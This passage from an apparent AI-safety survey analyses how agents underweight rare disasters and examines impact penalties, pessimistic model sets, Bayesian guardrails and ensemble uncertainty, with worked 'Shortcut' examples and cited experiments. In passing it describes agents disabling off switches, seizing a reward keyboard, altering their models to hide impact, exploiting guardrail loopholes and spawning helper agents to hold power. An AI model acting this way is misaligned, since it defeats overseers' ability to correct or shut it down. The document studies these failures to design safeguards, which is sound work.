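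Counting rare cases may not reveal the loss either. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Random changes to the generated data had pushed pictures of other items into the bag category and spread the typical bags out. Bags were not rare in this experiment, but a model could lose accidents in the same way, still generating plenty of minor ones after it had lost most of the serious ones.

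### Choosing from experience

An agent may have a rare loss in its records and still give it too little weight. Psychologists first studied this in people, who tend to underweight rare results when they learn a gamble's odds by trying it, but overweight them when they read the odds. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev documented the underweighting in 2004, and psychologists call the difference the description-experience gap. Small samples can produce such a gap, since someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a 1-in-10 result.

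*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared people with two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each of 100 rounds, participants chose between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that paid +1 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise. After each choice, they saw what both options had paid. The gamble loses 0.1 per round on average, but people chose it 71% of the time. The language models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received the results of earlier rounds.

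A second task reversed the signs, so the gamble usually lost 1 but gained 10 one time in ten. Although the gamble was now the better option, people chose it only 28% of the time and the models 14% to 49%. In both tasks, participants mostly chose as if the rare result mattered less than it should.

The models mainly reacted to the latest round. Across four tasks, 78% to 91% of their choices matched a strategy of picking whichever option had just paid more, compared with 67% of people's choices. After a loss of 10, the models usually avoided the gamble for one round and then went back to it. People took longer to react. They were most willing to gamble three rounds after a large loss, then grew more cautious. A shortage of data doesn't explain the models' choices, because the rare result came up about ten times in 100 rounds, and in one version of the experiment every prompt listed all the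 earlier results.

An agent that chose based only on the latest round would take Shortcut 99.9% of the time, avoiding it only just after a disaster, even if it had a complete record of past disasters. The stakes in the experiment were much lower, since the wrong choice lost only 0.1 per round on average.

Both language models are now old, and newer ones trained to reason choose differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on gambles with either stated odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much like an expected-value maximiser. The correlation with the maximiser's choices was at least 0.86 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for their conversational counterparts. Replacing stated odds with past payoffs affected the leading reasoning models only moderately, but it strongly affected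 the conversational models and most of the open-weight reasoning models.

However, Ge and colleagues used three pairs of options, and the lowest probability in any of them was 10%, which is not truly rare. They fitted a formula to choices with stated odds, in which a 10% chance counted as about 14% for GPT-5.1 and about 7% for the reasoning model Olmo 3 Think, though they advise caution in interpreting the fitted values. The study therefore does not show how reasoning models treat a 1-in-1,000 chance of a huge loss.

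Better reasoning also can't recover an outcome that is missing from the record. A list of 100 past payoffs from Shortcut would contain no disaster 90% of the time. A model that calculated perfectly from a list with no disaster would value Shortcut at +2, unless it had some other reason to suspect a danger.

### Why search finds the gaps

When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, that estimate may be high because it is wrong. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 100 actions, the highest averages about 2.5. The more actions the agent compares, the further the chosen action's value tends to fall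 below its estimate.

These errors can be very large when the agent's model misses a disaster. Suppose the agent can choose among 100 shortcuts, each with the same payoffs and the same 1-in-1,000 disaster as the original. Its model has a 5% chance of missing each disaster, independently of the others. The agent values a shortcut at +2 if the model misses its disaster and at −8 otherwise. The chance that the model misses at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The agent then picks a shortcut whose disaster is missing from the model, because only those look better than Routine. With a single shortcut, it would make this mistake only 5% of the time.

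With 100 shortcuts, the chance of a mistake would fall back to 5% only if the model missed no more than about one disaster in 2,000. Gathering data is a slow way to reach that rate. If the agent tried each shortcut 5,000 times, half a million trials in all, there would still be a 49% chance that at least one shortcut had produced no disasters.

Every shortcut in this example is dangerous, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 are safe and that all give the same reward when they go well. If the agent picks at random among those that look safe, it will choose a dangerous one only about 0.5% of the time. But dangerous actions may give a slightly higher reward, for instance because they skip a precaution that would reduce it. If the ten dangerous shortcuts gave a reward of 2.1 instead of 2, the agent would choose one whenever the model missed any of the ten disasters,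 which would happen 40% of the time. Selection is therefore most harmful when the dangerous actions also look most rewarding.

In reinforcement learning, researchers call this problem model exploitation. A planner may search thousands of action sequences in a learned model, and Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle. If the model no longer represents the obstacle, it may predict a clear path, and the planner may select that path. Errors can also build up over a long simulated sequence. A more powerful planner may do worse with the same model because it examines more sequences and is more likely to find one that the model gets badly wrong.

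An agent corrects many errors of this kind by trying the action, getting a poor result and updating its model. This works badly for rare disasters, because a shortcut whose risk the model underestimates nearly always turns out as the model predicted.

### What correlated errors change

The 99.4% figure holds only if the model misses each disaster independently. It may instead miss many for the same reason, for example because its training data never included that type of accident. If the model either missed all 100 disasters or represented them all correctly, the chance of a mistake would be 5%, no matter how many shortcuts the agent compared. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which the shortcuts come in groups of ten and the model misses either all or none of the disasters in each group.

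| Number of shortcuts | Independent misses | Misses shared within groups of ten | Misses shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 23% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 40% | 5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 99.4% | 5% |

Shared errors make mistakes less frequent but harder to notice. If the model misses one disaster out of 100, it values 99 similar actions at −8 and one at +2, which a designer might find suspicious. If it misses them all, no action stands out. Copies of a model also share its errors. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each copy faces Shortcut once a day. If the model has missed the disaster, every copy takes Shortcut, and the company can expect about one disaster a day.

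Correlation between models' errors also makes a second model less useful as a check. Suppose the agent takes a shortcut only if two models both rate it as safe. If each model independently misses 5% of disasters, both miss the same one only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of at least one mistake across 100 independent shortcuts falls from 99.4% to 22%. If the second model makes exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 99.4%. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that the AI weather models they tested tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, possibly because the models had learned from the same data. An ensemble trained on shared data could likewise rate a dangerous action as safe.

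## Impact penalties

Researchers designed impact penalties for agents whose reward function omits something people care about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested penalising "change to the environment", so that an agent would prefer ways of reaching its goal that disturb little else. Designers would then not have to list every object, such as a vase, that the agent must not break. But the agent has to use its own world model to predict how its actions would change the environment.

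### Baselines and relative reachability

Measuring change requires a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests three baselines in gridworlds, small environments made of squares. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes it did not cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent removes the sushi because the customer can't undo eating it.

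If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoids this problem.

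But doing nothing is not always safe. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. The stepwise baseline also discourages some useful cleanup. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing it again.

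Krakovna and colleagues measure change by relative reachability. For every possible state of the environment, the agent calculates how much harder that state is to reach now than from the baseline, then averages the results. States that have become easier to reach count as zero. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

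### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues use goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Q₁(s, a) is the expected total reward the agent could collect for the first auxiliary goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. With N auxiliary goals, and ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

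Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises an adjusted reward,

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. Scale is the total auxiliary reward the agent could attain after doing nothing, and dividing by it stops the penalty from depending on the units of reward.

Random auxiliary goals can work because an action that hinders one goal often hinders many others. For example, spilling paint in a factory interferes with most goals someone might have there, probably including goals the designers forgot to specify.

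The AUP penalty counts gains in what an agent can achieve as well as losses. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch. Disabling the switch would let it achieve far more than doing nothing, so AUP discourages that action, while a penalty on losses alone would not.

### Tests in gridworlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off switch. With 30 random auxiliary goals, the AUP agent avoided all five side effects. An agent using relative reachability failed two tests because it disabled the switch and put a rescued vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty failed three. In the crate test, AUP needed only five random goals to avoid the side effect.

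Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved on to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells live and die. The agent earned reward for building or clearing patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which had no effect on its reward. A neural network derived the agent's single auxiliary goal from 100,000 steps of random exploration. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

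| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward, compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Clear red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These results are good evidence that AUP reduces ordinary side effects, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters, because the gridworlds were deterministic and SafeLife offered many opportunities to damage green cells. It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond games. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) says impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments, partly because the agent must observe the state of the world, which advanced agents often cannot do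 fully.

### Where the world model enters

To calculate the penalty, an agent must predict what will happen if it acts, what will happen if it does nothing, and how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal afterwards. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that the agent uses its own imperfect world model to estimate both the baseline and the change from it. They found little research on this problem. They also warn that an agent might alter its model to make its actions appear to have less impact.

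The gridworld experiments did not test for such errors. Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

An error about the baseline can remove the penalty for a disaster as effectively as deleting the disaster from the agent's predictions. If the agent wrongly believes that the disaster is just as likely when it does nothing, it calculates no difference between acting and not acting, so the penalty is zero.

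### Shortcut with an impact penalty

Suppose the task reward omits the disaster, so Shortcut earns +2 whether or not the disaster happens, and Routine earns +1. Without a penalty, the agent takes Shortcut even if its world model is perfect. Suppose there is also one auxiliary goal, worth 1,000 if the disaster doesn't happen and nothing if it does. The penalty weight is 2, and the penalty is unscaled, as in SafeLife.

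The auxiliary goal is worth 1,000 whether the agent does nothing or chooses Routine. With an accurate model, Shortcut lowers the goal's expected value to 0.999 × 1,000 = 999. The difference is 1, so the weighted penalty is 2 and Shortcut's adjusted reward is 2 − 2 = 0. The agent chooses Routine, whose adjusted reward is still 1. If the model omits the disaster, the penalty is 0 and the agent chooses Shortcut.

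For a modelled probability p, the penalty is 2 × 1,000p, and the two actions tie at p = 1/2,000. The agent therefore chooses wrongly if it underestimates the probability by more than a factor of two. A plain maximiser tolerated a factor of ten, but only because its reward counted the disaster in full. When the reward omits the disaster, a plain maximiser chooses wrongly even with the correct probability, so the penalty is an improvement.

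### Rare impacts and cancelled losses

Even with a perfect model, AUP compares expected values, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing all 1,000 units of an auxiliary goal counts the same as a certain loss of one unit. With the scaling that Turner and colleagues used in their gridworlds, and their default weight of 0.67, the penalty for Shortcut would be only 0.00067. Matching the unscaled penalty of 2 would take a weight of 2,000, but the agent in those gridworlds never reached its goal with a weight above 1.

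Gains can also cancel losses. Suppose Shortcut raises the value of the auxiliary goal to about 1,001 whenever it goes well. The expected value is then 0.999 × 1,001.001, or 1,000, the same as if the agent did nothing. An agent with a perfect model therefore calculates no penalty and takes Shortcut. An agent that had deleted the disaster from its model would see only the gain, calculate a penalty of just over 2, and choose Routine. Adding auxiliary goals helps if Shortcut can lower the value of some of them without ever raising it, because AUP takes the absolute difference for each goal before adding the differences.

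One remedy is to penalise the expected absolute change, taking the size of the change in each outcome before averaging. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty works roughly this way, because it depends on the state the agent actually reaches. In the example, the gain and the loss each contribute about 1, so the weighted penalty is 4 and the agent refuses Shortcut. But when there is no gain to cancel the loss, this penalty is the same as AUP's and tolerates the same twofold underestimate.

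Penalising the worst possible change has a much stronger effect. Shortcut could destroy the whole auxiliary goal, so its penalty is 2,000 at any modelled probability above zero. The penalty stays the same however much the agent underestimates the probability of disaster, unless it sets that probability to zero. However, Routine probably also has some tiny chance of causing a disaster, perhaps one in a billion, so it would receive the same penalty and the agent would do nothing. Ignoring changes below some probability would let the agent act, but it would bring back the problems of tail discounting.

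*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes a measure that can also count a rare disaster at full size. It takes the largest change in expected value across many goals and many facts that might turn out to be true. Suppose Shortcut causes the disaster only when a certain valve is stuck, which happens 1 time in 1,000. If "the valve is stuck" is one of the facts, the measured change is the disaster's full size of 1,000, even if the agent badly underestimates how often valves stick. The measure fails only if the list of facts omits the stuck valve or the agent's model doesn't connect the valve to the disaster.

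### Raising the penalty weight

The simplest reply is to raise the weight λ, but a high enough weight also stops the agent from taking ordinary actions. In the Shortcut example, the tolerated underestimate equals the weight, so a weight of 100 would appear to allow a hundredfold error. But ordinary actions have small effects that are penalized too. Suppose Routine and Shortcut both lower the auxiliary goal by 0.05, apart from any disaster. Routine is then worth 1 − 0.05λ, so at any weight above 20 the agent prefers to do nothing.

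Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The table shows what would happen in this case.

| Size of underestimate | Weights at which the agent chooses Routine | First action it takes as the weight falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 to 20 | Routine |
| 5 times | About 5 to 20 | Routine |
| 10 times | About 10 to 20 | Routine |
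| 20 times | None | Shortcut |
| 100 times | None | Shortcut |
| Deletion | None | Shortcut |

Under deletion, the agent does nothing until the weight drops below 40, then takes Shortcut. No weight makes it prefer Routine, because the two actions have the same penalty and Shortcut has the higher reward. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that lowering the weight step by step could take an agent straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. In SafeLife, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also found that the agent stopped moving when they raised the weight far enough.

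A newer method adjusts the weight during use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's attainable values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of losses as the target. The weight rises after each loss and falls slightly after each safe decision, which provably keeps the long-run average loss at or below the target. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the chosen targets.

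Such a guarantee offers little protection against a rare disaster. With a target of 1%, each loss raises the weight by 0.99 of a step and each safe decision lowers it by 0.01. If one of 1,000 uses of Shortcut ended in disaster, that disaster would raise the weight by about 1 step and the safe uses would lower it by about 10. The agent would keep taking Shortcut, since a disaster rate of 0.1% is well within the target. A stricter target would help, but the weight would still rise only after a disaster. If the overseers also missed the danger and scored Shortcut the same as the safe default, the penalty would be zero at any weight.

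### Learning attainable values by trial and error

An agent can also learn attainable values from experience, without a world model. Turner and colleagues' model-free agent passed four of the five gridworld tests but failed the one with the off switch. An agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately seems to change little. In a simplified version of this case, with the gridworlds' discount rate, the single-step penalty is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250. Simulating several steps of inaction fixes this but requires a world model.

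Trial and error does not stop an agent from ignoring rare disasters either, because the agent learns no penalty for a disaster it has never seen. In SafeLife, the researchers stopped updating the network that estimated attainable values before they began training the agent with the penalty, so a type of disaster that first occurred later could not have changed those estimates.

Krakovna and colleagues' agents learned attainable values by keeping the best result they had seen, a method that assumes a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, this would make a risky position look safe. If an agent had once reached an auxiliary goal from that position, its estimate would stay high no matter how many later attempts ended in disaster.

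### Penalising acquired resources

AUP protects best against deletion when it penalises gains. Suppose Shortcut requires the agent to take control of extra computers, which raises the value of the auxiliary goal from 1,000 to 1,001. The weighted penalty is 2, so the agent chooses Routine even if its model contains no disaster. The agent only needs to predict the gain in resources, which is much easier to learn because it happens every time.

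This works for harms that require an agent to gain power first. It does not help if Shortcut skips a safety check, which gives the agent no lasting advantage. Relative reachability does not offer this protection because it counts only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a variant of AUP that does not offer it either, because the variant penalises only reductions in the values the agent imagines.

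Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage desirable changes. An agent might avoid the penalty by creating a second agent to hold the power. Naiff and Goel explain that AUP measures only what the original agent could achieve, so it may miss what the second agent can do.

### When every action has a large impact

A penalty that includes remote possibilities can count too much. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on election day. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and decides the election. Almost any action could have consequences this large, so an agent that counted them all would have to treat every action as high-impact.

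Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent to do nothing unless its penalty weight is very small, in which case the penalty would no longer prevent harmful side effects. The problem may get worse as agents improve, because an agent that predicts more consequences has more to count.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose counting only changes that the agent can predict in advance. If the AI has no idea which way breakfast will sway the voter, Alice's chance of winning is the same with apricots as with biscuits, and the measured impact is zero. One of their proposed penalties is the largest change in the probability of any broad description of the world. This solves the breakfast problem, but it also means that a small chance of disaster adds almost nothing to the penalty. Shortcut changes the probability of disaster by only 0.001, so it would get the same penalty as an action with a 1-in-1,000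 chance of causing any other noticeable change, however harmless.

Designers could instead limit how much detail the agent predicts. Lindner and colleagues reject this because an agent needs to foresee side effects to avoid them. They want a penalty that distinguishes a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane, which requires some measure of how bad each change would be. Such a penalty would help an agent only if its model still includes the hurricane.

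## Pessimism over a set of models

An agent that keeps many world models can avoid a disaster that its most probable model omits if another of its models includes it. Cohen and Hutter built their pessimistic agent on this idea.

### How the agent chooses

At every step, the agent updates the weights of its world models and ranks the models from most to least probable. It keeps models from the top of the list until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β of the total, such as 0.95, and drops the rest. A policy's worst-case value is its lowest expected reward under any of the kept models, and the agent follows the policy with the highest worst-case value.

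Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent sometimes defers to the mentor, who then chooses the action. To decide when to defer, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible on their scale of 0 to 1.

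Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward ½. The agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

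### Shortcut with two models

The earlier agent had two models, a dangerous one that is correct about Shortcut and a harmless one without the disaster. A plain maximiser chose Routine only when the dangerous model had a weight of at least about 10%. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 chooses Routine once that weight reaches 5%, because it then keeps both models and values Shortcut at −8. If the weight is lower, the harmless model covers more than 95% by itself and the agent drops the dangerous one.

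When the dangerous model has a weight of 5%, the overall modelled probability of disaster is 1 in 20,000. The pessimistic agent therefore tolerates a twentyfold underestimate, compared with tenfold for a plain maximiser. In this case, the general formula for the tolerated factor is 1/(1 − β), which gives 100 at β = 0.99 and 5 at β = 0.8.

| What the agent's models contain | Plain maximiser | Pessimistic agent, β = 0.95 |
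|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model has weight 50% | Routine | Routine |
| Dangerous model has weight 8% | Shortcut | Routine |
| Dangerous model has weight 4% | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| Dangerous model has weight 4%, and the loss is 100,000 | Routine | Shortcut |
| Every model gives the disaster a probability of 1 in 20,000 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| No model contains the disaster | Shortcut | Shortcut |

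With a loss of 100,000, the pessimistic agent is less careful than the plain maximiser. A larger loss lowers the plain maximiser's average, but the pessimistic agent drops the dangerous model however bad its disaster is. The cut at β excludes improbable models just as a discounting threshold excludes improbable outcomes.

Pessimism also doesn't help if all the models are wrong in the same way. If every model gives the disaster a probability of 1 in 20,000, Shortcut is worth 1.5 even under the most pessimistic model. The agent then tolerates only a tenfold error, like a plain maximiser.

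The same method can cover doubt about what the reward measures. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose reward is a number that an operator types at a keyboard. The reward might be whatever number someone enters under one model, and the operator's satisfaction under another. Seizing the keyboard would bring a high reward under the first model but a low one under the second, so a pessimistic agent that kept both models would leave the keyboard alone. They argue this informally and have not proved it.

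### A model for every disaster

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem relies on a very large class of models, which contains every world model that a computer program can run within certain limits on time and memory. For any event that a program can detect within similar limits, the class also contains a disaster model, which is identical to the true model until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, or even know that it would be bad.

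The disaster model and the true model make identical predictions until the event, so the agent's observations before then can't favor one model over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.

The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a given fraction of its starting value is at most that fraction. For example, it has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth. The disaster model's weight is always proportional to the true model's, so it will probably stay above a hundredth of its starting value too. The models that the agent drops have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so if β is high enough, a model with that much weight can't be one of them.

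While the agent keeps the disaster model, any policy that would cause the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else, or defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the starting weight of the true model μ, E is the event, and c_E is the starting weight of E's disaster model divided by w(μ).

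### What the guarantee requires

Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.1 and the disaster model is a thousand times less probable, so c_E is 0.001. The disaster model then starts with a weight of 0.0001.

| β | Guaranteed probability that the agent does not cause the event |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | No guarantee (the formula gives −499) |
| 0.9999 | 0% |
| 0.99999 | 90% |
| 0.999999 | 99% |

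An agent with β = 0.95 might still avoid the event, but the theorem gives no assurance that it will.

Letting the mentor act first can raise w(μ), because the resulting observations shift weight towards the true model. It does not raise c_E, which depends on how much less probable the disaster model was at the start. If the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, a c_E of 0.001 corresponds to about ten extra bits. For an event that took 50 extra bits to describe, the same 99% assurance would require 1 − β to be below about 10⁻¹⁸. Any fixed β therefore protects only against events with short enough descriptions.

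A high β also makes the agent reluctant to do harmless new things, because some model predicts disaster for those too. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would still outperform people, who often fail to exploit patterns that their observations make 99% certain. That argument is less convincing for an agent that needs 99.9999% certainty.

The theorem applies to Shortcut if the event is "someone takes Shortcut". The agent then avoids Shortcut even if all its other models omit the disaster. But if the mentor takes Shortcut once, there is a 99.9% chance that it ends well and earns an ordinary reward. That reward would contradict the disaster model's prediction of zero reward, so the model's weight would drop to zero. The agent would then have to rely on having kept the true model, or another model that includes the danger. If it keeps the true model, the worst-case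 value of Shortcut can't exceed −8, but only if the reward function accounts for the disaster. The disaster model didn't need this condition, because it predicted zero reward regardless of what the reward function omitted.

Cohen and Hutter note that their algorithm is tractable only if the class of models is very simple, so it is not practical for a powerful agent.

### Bounding the probability of harm

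*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that uses a set of credible models to check each action an agent proposes. The guardrail rejects an action if the probability of harm is above a chosen limit under at least one of these models.

A model is credible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked models. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true model's starting weight is 0.1 and the designer wants 99% assurance, α must be below 0.001.

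This is much less demanding than a β of 0.999999, because the guardrail only has to keep the true model and needs no disaster model. In the case with two models, it keeps the dangerous one as long as its weight is at least about 0.1%, so it tolerates roughly a thousandfold underestimate. The limit on harm must also be below 1 in 1,000, or the guardrail will allow Shortcut even when it estimates the risk correctly. The guarantee requires the true model to be in the class and to include the harm.

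Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely models of the rewards, one of which was correct, and updated their weights exactly. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. As α approached one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all the models. For 99% assurance in this test, α would have to be below about 0.00001, which is so low that the agent could do very little.

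The test did not cover a missing or badly weighted model. In a realistic system, the designers would have to estimate the weights, probably with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list the errors of such an estimator as an open problem and ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in it. If the network made the true model's weight a hundred times too low, α would have to be about a hundred times lower, but the designers wouldn't know how large the error was.

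### What an ensemble leaves out

In practice, developers usually replace the large class of models with an ensemble of a few neural networks and give each network equal weight. In an ensemble of five, each has a weight of 20%, so the agent keeps all five once β reaches 0.8, and raising β further makes no difference.

An ensemble this small is unlikely to contain a disaster model. If the disaster model had a weight of 0.0001 and the agent drew models at random by weight, the agent would need about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of including it. An ensemble of trained networks is probably even less likely to contain one, because training does not reward a network for predicting a catastrophe that has never happened.

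Suppose five networks learn about Shortcut from the same 1,000 trials. The trials have a 37% chance of including no disaster, in which case all five networks may value Shortcut at +2. The lowest value among them is then +2, and their disagreement is zero. Training each network on a random resample of the same trials would not help, because the data contain no disaster. If each network had its own 1,000 trials, the chance that none of the five saw a disaster would fall to 0.7%, but the developers could expect about five disasters while collecting the data.

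### Penalties for disagreement

Much of the evidence on ensembles comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try new actions during training. *MOPO* (2020) trains a model of the environment and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. *MOReL* (2020) classifies each combination of situation and action as known or unknown. In its planning model, an unknown action leads to a large penalty and a permanent halt. The halt resembles Cohen and Hutter's disaster model, but the method typically classifies an action as unknown when the predictions of an ensemble of networks differ, so an action for which the predictions are similar does not trigger the halt.

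In MOPO's tests, penalizing disagreement worked significantly better than no penalty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared several such penalties with the models' true errors on two simulated robots, a runner and a hopper. On data from policies other than those in training, the spread of the ensemble's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true error. On data from policies that had exploited the model's mistakes, the correlation stayed at 0.79 for the hopper but fell to 0.61 for the runner.

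Lu and colleagues also used the spread as an alarm for the worst 1% of errors. Averaged over different alarm settings, only about a quarter of the alarms were correct. This is far better than the 1% expected from random alarms, but too unreliable to be the only safeguard against a severe failure. The ensemble could also be confident about situations far from its training data.

Better benchmark scores don't necessarily mean that a penalty has corrected the model's errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true one, which made the uncertainty and the penalty zero. The methods then failed on most tasks, whereas the agents should have improved if model errors had been the main problem.

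Sims and colleagues traced the failure to short simulations. An agent may reach some states only at the last simulated step, so it never tries actions from them or corrects its estimates of their value. It then seeks out the states it has overvalued. Penalties for uncertainty had been unintentionally suppressing this problem.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty and maximises the average over the ensemble. Across 33 datasets, this method was competitive with leading conservative ones and set new records on seven. It used simulations of several hundred steps, which reduced the overvaluation, but it still used disagreement between the models to decide when to stop a simulation.

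A simpler experiment by Ni and colleagues shows when average-case planning is better. An agent chooses between two arms of a gambling machine and has data only on the first, which pays off half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times higher for the untried arm. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent never tries that arm, even if it is much better. An agent that maximises the average tries it and switches to it if it pays more. Trying the unknown arm makes sense when a bad result means losing one unit of reward, but not when the result could be irreversible.

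The experiment also shows that an ensemble can detect an action nobody has tried. Shortcut is a harder case, because the data may contain a thousand trials of it that all went well. These benchmarks reveal little about such cases, because they reward good average performance and, as Lu and colleagues noted in 2021, work on learned models in offline reinforcement learning had so far used only deterministic environments.

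### Confident on a slippery floor

Disagreement between models remains a standard measure of uncertainty. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ensemble because it balances accuracy and computation well, but warns that the uncertainty estimates may not match reality outside the training data. *UNIQ* (2026) treats disagreement as a reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs and recalibrates its size for each task. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states conditions under which disagreement provably stays above zero outside the training data. This is compatible with Young's result, which rests on different assumptions and concerns a kind of training that makes disagreement vanish.

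However, familiar inputs can have consequences that the models haven't seen before. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three networks to predict what the robot's camera would show next, then changed the simulation partway through each run and compared it with an otherwise identical run without the change.

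| Change | Physical prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| Pusher and block grip each other | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Lighting changes, physics stays the same | Not a physical change | 1.13 times |

On the slippery floor, the ensemble's error nearly tripled while the disagreement among its models fell by a quarter. An alarm that went off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the runs on this floor. The ensemble reacted more to a change in lighting than to any change in friction.

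Training did not require the networks to learn about friction, because friction was the same in all the training data. On the normal floor, the block moved only when the robot pushed it, so a single image and the robot's action were nearly enough to predict the next image. When Khan and Šiljak removed all signs of earlier motion from the images, the prediction error changed by at most a few percent, even on the slippery floor.

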